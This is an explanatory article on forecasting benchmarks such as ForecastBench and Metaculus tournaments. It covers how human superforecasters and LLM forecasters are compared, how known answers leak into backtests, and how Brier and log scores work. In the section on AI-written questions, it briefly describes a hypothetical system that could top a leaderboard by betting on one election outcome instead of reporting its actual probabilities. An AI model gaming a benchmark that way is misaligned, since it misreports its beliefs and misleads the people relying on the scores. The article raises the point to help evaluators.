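# Human and AI forecasters on forecasting benchmarks, and whether forecasting skill carries over to long-range questions

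## Probability forecasts, superforecasters and AI forecasters

A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 100% that a person or machine assigns to an event whose outcome nobody knows yet. Forecasting benchmarks collect these numbers on many questions and, once the outcomes are known, score the forecasters on how close their numbers came. The US intelligence community funded large forecasting contests among people in the early 2010s. Since 2024, researchers have also run them with AI systems, mostly large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with search tools.

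### One question, from wording to outcome

A typical example is *How many total vehicles will Tesla deliver in 2025?* (2025), which opened on 13 May 2025 on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The question divided all possible totals into seven brackets, from "fewer than 1,640,000" to "2,040,000 or more". It set 31 December as the last day for forecasts and specified that Tesla's press release on fourth-quarter production and deliveries would determine the answer. It also gave the 2024 total, 1,789,226.

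Over the next seven and a half months, 37 people entered 200 forecasts, each giving a probability for each of the seven brackets. The final crowd forecast was 60% for the lowest bracket, 27% for the one above it and 13% for the other five combined. Tesla then reported 1,636,129 deliveries, and the site settled the question in favour of the lowest bracket, a step forecasters call resolution. The time between a forecast and the date the outcome is known is called the horizon. It was more than seven months for someone who answered on the opening day and a few days for someone who answered at Christmas.

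The total fell 3,871 vehicles below the line, about a quarter of one percent of the year's deliveries. Because margins can be this small, question writers have to decide odd cases in advance, especially when money is at stake. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoffs depend on a future outcome. If a contract that pays one dollar when an event happens trades at 30 cents, the price implies a probability of roughly 30%. Struct's *Will Tesla deliver less than 350000 vehicles in Q1 2026?* is one such market, with 1,132 traders. Under its rules, a figure exactly between two brackets would count for the higher one, and the lowest bracket would win if Tesla published nothing by 31 May. Neither rule was needed, because Tesla (2026) reported 358,023 deliveries on 2 April. That figure was also the answer to "How many vehicles will Tesla deliver globally in Q1 2026?", which the forecasting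 site Metaculus asked AI systems in a tournament that spring.

### Why one outcome settles so little

The event happened, but that alone doesn't show whether the 60% was right, since a forecaster who says 60% also expects such events not to happen four times in ten. A forecast from a year earlier is harder to judge. In Metaculus' *What will the total number of Tesla vehicle deliveries be for Q1 2025?* (2025), 50 forecasters gave a median of about 357,000 deliveries and a 35.2% chance of fewer than 350,000. The actual figure was below 350,000, so the median was too high, but an outcome given more than a one-in-three chance should not be surprising.

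*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) names Mill and Keynes among those who doubted that one-off events have probabilities. Its case for using numbers is largely practical, and its example is the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The US joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean a higher chance than 30%. A number would have removed the ambiguity. Anyone can also check the accuracy of numerical forecasts later, if there are enough of them.

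Two properties matter in that check. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which such events happen. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* applies the usual test: of all forecasts made at 20%, about 20% should come true, of those made at 30% about 30%, and so on up the scale. Discrimination is skill at giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose that three forecasters answer the same twenty questions, and that ten of the events happen:

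| Forecaster | Probability on ten questions where eight events happened | Probability on ten questions where two events happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | 99% | 1% |

A is perfectly calibrated, since half of the twenty events happened, but has no discrimination. B has both. C sorts the questions exactly as B does and so discriminates just as well, but one in five of the events C called nearly certain did not happen. Someone who knew this could correct C's forecasts by reading every 99% as 80%. A's forecasts can't be corrected this way because they contain no information about which events were more likely. The Brier score, the most common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between probability and outcome, so it depends on both calibration and discrimination.

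A does have the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. Most good forecasts start from base rates. For example, about 70% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve No, so a forecaster who knew nothing else about a question would do well to start near a 30% chance of Yes.

Twenty questions are far too few to test a forecaster properly. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance, exactly eight will happen only about 30% of the time. Benchmarks need hundreds of questions because luck has such a large effect on small samples.

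### The human side

Benchmarks compare machines with several different groups of people. *ForecastBench* (2024), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, collected forecasts from the general public and from expert forecasters on a random subset of its questions. These experts are skilled at forecasting, which is different from knowing a subject, and subject knowledge does not guarantee good probabilities. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* points to a group of practised forecasters on Metaculus, without expertise in the subject, who appear to have outperformed specialists in infectious disease modelling on several COVID-19 forecasts. It attributes overconfidence partly to a lack of feedback. Weather forecasters, who get plenty of feedback, are particularly well calibrated.

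The best-known human forecasters came out of a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical and economic events. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the teams could use any mix of strategies, and the subjects ranged from naval clashes in the South China Sea to the spread between Spanish and German bond yields. The questions typically resolved within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, so IARPA could check the forecasts while the programme was still running.

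Mellers and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year with volunteers. At the end of each year it named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together. If their results had been mostly luck, their accuracy should have fallen back toward the average the following year. Mellers and colleagues found that they stayed accurate from year to year, over hundreds of questions. The superforecasters' fine distinctions between probabilities were also informative, since accuracy fell significantly when the researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 10%.

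Some of this skill looks teachable. The project's training had people consider several reference classes (sets of similar past cases that give a base rate) before the details of the event. The behaviour that best predicted accuracy was how often a person updated a forecast.

Metaculus picks its Pro Forecasters for their excellent record on its platform and their history of explaining their reasoning clearly, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*. Ten of them compete against AI forecasters, which Metaculus calls bots, in its tournaments. The Pro Forecasters are a different group from the superforecasters, so a result against one group may not hold against the other.

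### Why a median is hard to beat

The human figure in these comparisons is usually the group's median, or middle, forecast. Groups do well because individual errors partly cancel. If one forecaster says 40%, another says 80%, and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. Their mean forecast, 60%, has a squared error of 0.16. The mean forecast's squared error is never larger than the members' average. It can be larger than the best member's, as it is here, but nobody knows beforehand who the best member will be. The median can do worse than the members' average, but in practice it behaves much like the mean and is less affected by one extreme forecast.

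How much a group gains depends on how far its members err together. If each forecaster's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of *n* forecasters has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Averaging the predictions of ten forecasters with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to a tenth of a single forecaster's. If the correlation between their errors is one half, averaging reduces the variance only to 55%, and adding more forecasters can't bring it below 50%.

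A team's members also have to be reasonably good. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of bots with the ten Pros on a scale where zero is a tie and a negative score means the bots did worse. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The Good Judgment Project combined forecasts by giving more weight to recent ones and to people with better records. It then applied an exponent, estimated from the data, that could push the combined probability toward 0 or 1. The reasoning is that each member has only part of the evidence, so a simple mean understates what the group knows. The method beat the simple mean of a control group by as much as 60%.

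This makes it hard to compare one model with a human median. A reader argued in a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* that a single LLM should be compared with a single superforecaster, or a crowd of LLMs with a crowd of superforecasters. The objection has some merit, because a model that only ties with the median has probably outdone most of the people behind it. But the strongest AI entries are rarely single forecasts any more, so both sides now benefit from combining forecasts. Comparing teams can also give a different impression from comparing individuals. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the top-ten bot team finished close behind the Pro team, while nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every individual bot.

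### What an AI forecaster does

An AI forecaster is an LLM that outputs probabilities for questions, usually with search tools and several combined runs. Among the simplest are the dozens of bots that Metaculus runs on one shared prompt of about 30 lines. Each bot searches for news, and the model then writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes, and finally a probability. The prompt includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly. Each bot makes five forecasts this way, and Metaculus enters a combination of them.

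Cassi, a company whose system has ranked near the top of ForecastBench, has published a fuller recipe. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe it as it stood in January 2026:

1. The system breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them.
2. It retrieves current material through a web search service and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
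3. Several models make forecasts from that material. In the run described these were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.
4. Another LLM reads their reasoning and produces a final forecast.
5. If the question comes from a prediction platform, the system compares its forecast with the market price. Where the two disagree significantly, an LLM reviews the forecast and may adjust it.

The last step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. It also makes Cassi's forecasts depend partly on the opinion of a mostly human crowd, so it is harder to tell how much of their accuracy comes from the AI alone.

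For the Tesla question, step 1 might produce sub-questions about sales in China, the end of a tax credit, or deliveries in the quarters already reported. A base rate could come from checking how often a weak first quarter led to a weak year in the past, and how weak those years were. Telling the Future (2026), written by a human forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that an LLM can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week, and so can base almost every part of a forecast on explicit historical frequencies. It also lists flaws in these systems, including failure to read some web pages, occasional mistakes in applying probability, and too much confidence in their own reasoning.

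Builders disagree about how complex a forecasting system should be. The AI company xAI gave its Grok model search and a programming tool, averaged eight forecasts, and tied with Cassi in that January ranking. Builders also disagree about whether to correct the probabilities as a final step. Cassi doesn't, because it finds that current models are already well calibrated, but *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that such a correction, fitted to earlier forecasts, improved the Brier score of Metaculus's bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. There is less disagreement about combining forecasts, which 86% of the winners in Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament did. However, repeated runs of one model are likely to share that model's mistakes, and the maker of the best open-source bot in spring 2026 included Grok because its errors correlated only weakly with those of the other models.

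Human and AI forecasters differ most clearly in cost and speed. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that a forecast from human superforecasters sometimes costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### Near questions and distant ones

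Benchmarks can compare the accuracy of human and AI forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months, because the outcomes soon become known. By late 2026, the best human and AI forecasters were too close to tell apart on both ForecastBench and Metaculus. It is harder to determine whether accuracy on such questions carries over to questions that resolve in years or decades, which bear on many of the highest-stakes decisions.

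A companion to Good Judgment Open's Tesla question shows the difficulty. On the same day, the site opened *How many total vehicles will Tesla deliver in 2027?* (2025), to be settled by the same kind of press release. The crowd's final forecast was much more spread out than on the first question, with 44% on fewer than 1,800,000 vehicles and 9% on 2,800,000 or more. The answer won't be known until Tesla reports its 2027 results, and the site told participants it would review their forecasts but not score them.

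Short contests alone cannot fill that gap. The Metaculus Cup, which an AI won for the first time in September 2026, lasts four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this rigorously.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked how likely it is that the rate of common colds in the United States will halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%, depending on how the question was read. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but three forecasters who start from the same base rates and published evidence could easily make the same mistake,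 and nobody can score them before 2040.

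## Where benchmark questions come from and how known answers leak in

A forecasting benchmark needs a steady supply of questions that will have clear answers but don't have them yet. Every night, ForecastBench's software gathers candidates from nine sources, drops those that are badly worded or already settled, and uses a small language model to sort the rest by topic. When *ForecastBench* came out in 2024, the question bank held 6,435 questions.

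### How ForecastBench assembles a round

Market questions come from four prediction markets and forecasting platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The software favours heavily traded questions because they tend to be better. It creates dataset questions by filling in templates with regularly updated data from ACLED (which tracks conflict and protest worldwide), the economic databases FRED and DBnomics, Yahoo Finance, and Wikipedia. ACLED supplied half of the original question bank, so the designers drew equal numbers of questions from each source.

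The Forecasting Research Institute gives examples from the round of 28 September 2025. One dataset question asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later. Another asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30-day period over the past year. The market questions included whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between 2 June and 30 September.

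Forecasters give one probability for a market question and up to eight for a dataset question, one for each date 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years after the deadline.

*Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes a timetable that repeats every two weeks. Ten days before the deadline, the software draws 500 questions from the bank, 250 of each kind. It also records each market question's current price, which forecasters later see with the question. AI teams receive the questions at midnight UTC and must return their forecasts by the end of that day. The short window is meant to make answering by hand impractical and to leave teams less time to game the system.

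A new system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, which is about how long the institute needs to estimate the system's accuracy reliably. By then, only the 7-day and 30-day forecasts on dataset questions have come due, so a system's first ranking depends mostly on short-range accuracy. Longer forecasts count later. The superforecasters made theirs in July 2024, so their three-year forecasts come due in July 2027 and their ten-year forecasts in July 2034.

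The 2024 version had 1,000 questions per round, and half of them were pairs. Forecasters had to give a probability for every combination of two events, for example that the S&P 500 reaches a record high and the United States enters a recession. Multiplying the two separate probabilities gives the wrong answer because the events are related. Only the AI systems were given these questions, because the designers considered expert human time too expensive to spend on them.

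### What the questions reward

Dataset questions mostly reward looking things up. For the riots question, a system can retrieve past counts, work out how often a 30-day total exceeded the yearly average, and answer with roughly that frequency. LLMs may have an advantage over people at this, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The institute considers market questions in some ways a better test of human-like skill, because they often call for judgment about novel, one-off events.

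Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, describes some of ForecastBench's market questions as dataset questions "in market clothing", such as the price of a commodity on a given date or the number of casualties in a continuing war. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in finding fault with the benchmark's comparison of human and AI forecasters, but anyone can check this point against the published questions.

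Many market questions are also nearly settled by the time forecasters see them. The India–Pakistan question, for example, covered four months but had only two days left. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Such questions do little to separate good forecasters from mediocre ones. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% has a squared error of 0.0001 and one who said 5% has 0.0025. The difference becomes large only in the rare cases where the near-certain outcome doesn't occur. The share is probably high because the questions are sampled from whatever is open, and a question can stay open long after its answer has become fairly obvious.

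Metaculus takes the more laborious approach of having its staff write the questions for its AI tournaments. These questions resolve within months. They can call for a number or a choice among several outcomes, as the question about Tesla's deliveries in early 2026 did, while ForecastBench has so far collected only yes-or-no probabilities. In July 2026 the institute announced new dataset questions, and questions about ranges of values, for that autumn. When announcing its benchmark FutureEval, Metaculus (2026) argued that developers can't train on staff-written questions directly and that writers can keep making them harder as AI improves. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench's templates and data sources are public, so AI developers can prepare for them in a way that the superforecasters of 2024 could not.

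Staff-written questions have their own bias because people choose the topics. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that forecasting platforms lean toward subjects that competitive forecasters find interesting. ForecastBench inherits some of this bias through its market questions.

### Questions written by AI

Good Judgment also points out that no benchmark measures the work of deciding what to ask. In its own trials, AI systems assumed the existence of data that nobody collects and wrote ambiguous rules for settling questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had better results with a system in which AI agents check questions written by other agents.

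The process starts with a text such as a news article. An agent with web search proposes one to seven rough questions from it, and another agent adds precise rules for settling each one. Other agents then rate every question for quality, for ambiguity and for whether an AI could settle it later, and the system keeps only those with the top rating on all three. From 2,500 texts the agents wrote 14,073 questions, of which 1,499 remained after filtering and removing duplicates. Web search was essential at the first step because, without it, the models tended to write questions that sounded plausible but made no sense, such as whether a space mission would take place by the end of 2025 when it had already been moved to 2026.

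The agents wrote the questions around the start of October 2025, and all were due to resolve by the end of the year. In January three AI agents settled them, with a fourth deciding where the three disagreed. A human expert then settled a random sample of 100 by hand. The agents had settled two of these incorrectly and had failed to declare another two void. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that the system settles about 95% of questions correctly and that about 96% of its questions are sound.

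They compare the remaining 4% with Metaculus, which has annulled roughly 8% of its questions. The lower rate is encouraging, but the sample contained only three unsound questions, and the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates could be equal. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions were somewhat stricter, rejecting 8% as ambiguous or flawed and another 17% as trivial or uninteresting.

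The saving in labour is much less doubtful. The expert took an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question, so resolving all 1,499 by hand would take about 325 hours. The questions also separated stronger models from weaker ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179 (lower is better). About 29% of the questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who answered 29% every time would have scored about 0.207.

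A large set of questions can contain less information than its size suggests. Of the 1,499 questions, 121 concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza. Few were near-duplicates, but a single turn in the negotiations could decide many of them at once. Paleka and colleagues describe how a system could exploit such links. If it faced many questions in 2023 about American politics in 2025, and gave each side an even chance of winning the 2024 presidential election, it could pick a winner and answer everything else on that assumption. It would be as likely to score very badly as very well, but it would have a much better chance of topping the leaderboard than if it reported its actual probabilities.

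### Why developers test on the past

Live questions can take months to resolve, so many developers use backtests to check quickly whether a change to a prompt or search tool helped. A backtest tests a forecaster on events that have already happened while withholding later information. This works poorly with people because they can't forget what they know. An AI system can start afresh each time, as the Hindustan Times explains, so its owners can give it a snapshot of past data, change the instructions and run the same questions again.

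Bosse and colleagues included a small backtest in their study. Gemini 3 Pro came out after they had gathered their evidence in October 2025, so they gave it the material that GPT-5 had collected that month and put the October date in its instructions. The result of such a test counts as a forecast only if neither the model nor the material contains information about the outcome. When such information gets in, it is called leakage, and Paleka and colleagues trace several ways this can happen.

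### How the answer gets in

A model may have learned a question's outcome in training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data supposedly ends, to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, not to guarantee that the model knows nothing about those events. The date may cover only the main stage of training, and later stages that use people's feedback may add a few newer facts.

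Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o whose stated cutoff was October 2023. They asked it when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, and the correct city. This suggests that its training data included events after the stated cutoff, but doesn't prove it, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

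Text that a company adds to a model's prompt can also leak answers. The standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude chatbot reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A model's release date is a much safer boundary than its stated cutoff, provided that nobody updates those instructions afterwards. But using only events after the release leaves fewer resolved questions, and for a new model there may be almost none.

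Known answers can also leak in through search. In a backtest, the developer usually limits the search engine to pages dated before a certain day. But website owners often edit pages without changing the date, and an old article can appear beside newer comments or headlines. In one example from Paleka and colleagues, a search for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, was limited to January to September 2024. It returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

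A search engine ranks old pages using what has become important since, so the ranking can reveal later events even when the pages themselves contain no new information. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 put the Wuhan Institute of Virology near the top, although few people outside the field had reason to look for it before the pandemic.

Some developers have a second program discard any article that mentions later events. This catches the obvious cases but may distort what is left. For example, an article might have pointed toward the wrong answer until someone updated it with the outcome. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version, but the backtested system receives neither version. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching only sources with reliable dates, or keeping copies of the web from different periods. To prevent leaks through ranking,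 developers would need an older or simpler search method, which would probably find worse material.

Numerical records have the same weakness. In November 2001 the energy company Enron restated its earnings back to 1997, and many databases no longer show the original figures. A backtest using those databases would give a model lower profit figures than investors had at the time.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answer, even without training data or search. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest in 2025 could include this question because she had died, which settled the answer as No. A Yes could not have been settled until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 and that every question in it has an answer can therefore rule out Yes without knowing anything about her health.

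Questions that researchers write from news reports after the fact tend to be worse, because the news mostly covers things that happened and includes details nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimated that over 90% of the dataset's questions were similarly over-specific, though they admit the estimate is subjective. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right. The FutureSearch system also starts from news articles, but it avoids this problem because its agents wrote the questions before the outcomes existed.

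Benchmark builders can avoid cases like Queen Elizabeth's by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the time of the test. This removes many long-range questions, which are already scarce.

Other people's forecasts sometimes leak in too. In May 2023, Manifold opened a question on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and many people bet on it and explained their reasoning. An AI that finds that page can match the human crowd by copying its forecast. This can also happen in live tests, including on ForecastBench, where the market price comes with the question.

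### Measuring the effect on scores

Researchers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) show that this comparison can't identify leakage. They tested five leading models using only ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised an outcome. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd.

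Models legitimately know more about the period around their training cutoff than about events a year later. Better results on older questions may reflect this fresher knowledge, memorised outcomes, or both. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't distinguish these two causes, however many questions the test contains.

They also work out what a partial leak is worth. Let *h* be the probability a model would honestly give, and let *y* be the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose leaked information moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from *h* to *y*. The remaining error is (1 − *w*)(*h* − *y*), so the squared error falls by

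(*h* − *y*)² × *w*(2 − *w*).

If a forecaster would have given an event a 30% chance without a leak, and the event happened, the squared error would be 0.49. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, cuts the error by three quarters, to about 0.12. If the forecast would already have been 95%, a leak could reduce the error by at most 0.0025. A few leaks on questions with surprising outcomes can therefore affect the average score more than many leaks on easy ones.

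To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on text that included invented news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other, and the rest of the text was the same. A single document improved the Brier score on its question by about 0.01, and 64 documents, the most they tested, improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth. The formula predicted most of this pattern but overstated the gain on the hardest questions.

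Separating leakage from fresh knowledge requires an outside reference, such as the model's training cutoff or a second model. Fresh knowledge should fade gradually around the cutoff, while memorised outcomes stop there, so a sudden drop in accuracy at that date suggests a leak. A second model can serve as a reference if it can't have seen the outcomes and its knowledge ages in a similar way. If its Brier score worsens by 0.03 between two periods and the suspect model's worsens by 0.05, the extra 0.02 is the estimated leak. Adding 0.02 to the suspect model's Brier score for the earlier period gives a leakage-adjusted score.

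Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among the leading models they tested on forecasting questions. GPT-5.5's advantage over forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. This drop can't be used as a correction to its whole backtest score. In the planted experiment, the drop at the cutoff was about twice the true average gain per question, partly because the training had also made the model worse on later questions.

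They found no significant leakage for five other models whose scores had looked suspicious on the usual check. But the tests could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.05 to 0.1. In October 2025 the gap between the superforecasters and the best LLM on ForecastBench was 0.02, so a leak too small for these tests to detect could still reverse a comparison between people and machines.

### The parity claims of 2024

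Before 2024, researchers generally found that AI systems were worse than human crowds at forecasting world events, according to *Forecasting with LLMs*. In late February 2024, two preprints reported that systems combining several language models did as well as a crowd, or only slightly worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) likened these results to FutureSearch's earlier claim that its own AI was as good as experienced forecasters.

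The first paper, by Halawi and colleagues at Berkeley, describes a system that searched for news and came close to the accuracy of the crowd. This was a demanding standard, since the simple average of all forecasts in an Astral Codex Ten contest had scored at the 95th percentile. But the result came from a backtest on questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and it relied on the models' stated training cutoffs as evidence that they had not already seen the answers.

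Paleka and colleagues later found that at least 3.8% of the questions gave away their own answers. One was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Because the question had been resolved by January 2024, the answer had to be Yes. This flaw alone can't explain the result. Even if the system would otherwise have done no better than a coin flip on those questions and the flaw let it answer them perfectly, its average Brier score would have improved by only about 0.01. The effect of leaks through search or training is harder to bound.

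Schoenegger and colleagues avoided leaked answers by having an ensemble of 12 models forecast in real time, alongside people in a tournament. The ensemble rivalled the human crowd, but on only 31 questions, which is too few to establish much. Suppose the difference in squared error between the ensemble and the crowd varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 31 questions, the 95% margin of error on the average difference would be about 0.05 in either direction. Reliably detecting a true gap of 0.02 would take more than 400 questions.

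FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, from September 2024, criticised both papers and two others for presenting their results carelessly and misleading the public. FutureSearch disclosed a conflict of interest, since simple systems that could forecast better than people would have made much of its work obsolete.

Models soon looked weaker in live tests on more questions. In the first ForecastBench comparison, which Halawi co-wrote, leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo did about as well as the median of people with little or no forecasting experience. Superforecasters were significantly more accurate, even when the models had news search and could see the crowd's forecasts. On Metaculus, according to Wilson, the Pro Forecasters scored higher than the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and their lead was statistically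 significant in three. The lead nearly disappeared in 2026.

These tests used stronger human forecasters than the February preprints did. Halawi's and Schoenegger's teams compared their systems with ordinary forecasting crowds, and their conclusions about that comparison may have been roughly right. The later results show that matching such a crowd in early 2024 did not mean matching the best human forecasters.

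## How forecasts are scored

On a single question, the Brier score depends only on the forecast, *f*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Its main rival, the logarithmic score or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

log score = ln(*P*(outcome))

Lower Brier scores are better. Log scores are zero at best and otherwise negative, so higher is better.

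| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Log score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | −0.51 | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | −0.001 | 0.998 | −6.91 |

Brier and log scores differ most on confident errors. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so someone who wrongly says 99.9% does barely worse than someone who wrongly says 99%. The log penalty grows by 2.3 every time the probability given to the actual outcome falls tenfold, and it is infinite if that probability is zero. Metaculus prevents infinite penalties by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. It prefers log scores because they are more sensitive below 10% and above 90%, and forecasting consequential events in those ranges is one of its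 main goals.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, an honest forecaster who says 17% earns 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% earns 0.80.

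The Brier score passes. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *f*. The score will be (1 − *f*)² with probability *p* and *f*² with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected value is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when *f* = *p*. A forecast 10 points off the true probability worsens the expected score by 0.01, and one 20 points off worsens it by 0.04. The log score is also strictly proper, because its expected value, *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*), is highest at *f* = *p*.

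Even with a proper scoring rule, a contest can still reward dishonest forecasts if it combines scores badly. On its main site, Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open. It gives the example of an employee who sees a 20% chance of being fired after a review this week and, failing that, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If scoring stopped as soon as the question was settled, this forecast would have an expected score of 36, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Saying 99% this week and 5% afterwards would have an expected score of 68, because if the firing came this week, only the 99% forecast would count. Metaculus therefore gives the weeks after an early settlement a score of zero and includes them in the average. The expected score is then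 56 for the honest strategy and 48 for the dishonest one. The AI tournaments avoid the problem by scoring only the forecast standing when a question closes, which Metaculus calls a spot score.

### What goes into a Brier score

An average Brier score can be split into three parts. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, so that group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* forecasts, all at probability *f*ₖ, and let *o*ₖ be the share of events in that group that happened. If *b* is the share that happened overall, then

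Brier score = Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The first sum is calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The second is discrimination, which lowers the score and is large when the frequency of events differs widely between the forecaster's groups. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the questions.

Of the three imaginary forecasters introduced earlier, A gave every event a 50% chance. B gave an 80% chance to each event in a group where eight in ten happened, and 20% to each in a group where two in ten happened. C gave 99% and 1% to the same two groups.

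| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| C | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.196 | −0.93 |

B scores best under both rules, but the rules rank C differently. C does better than A on the Brier score, because C's ability to tell the questions apart helps more than the overconfidence hurts. On the log score, C does worse than A, who couldn't tell the questions apart at all. Both rules are strictly proper, so propriety alone doesn't determine which of two imperfect forecasters is better.

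The uncertainty term in the Brier score is highest, at 0.25, when half of the events happen. If only 10% happen, it is 0.09, and a forecaster who always says 10% will get a Brier score of 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual questions. A Brier score may therefore be low because the questions were easy, so benchmarks adjust for difficulty when forecasters have answered different questions.

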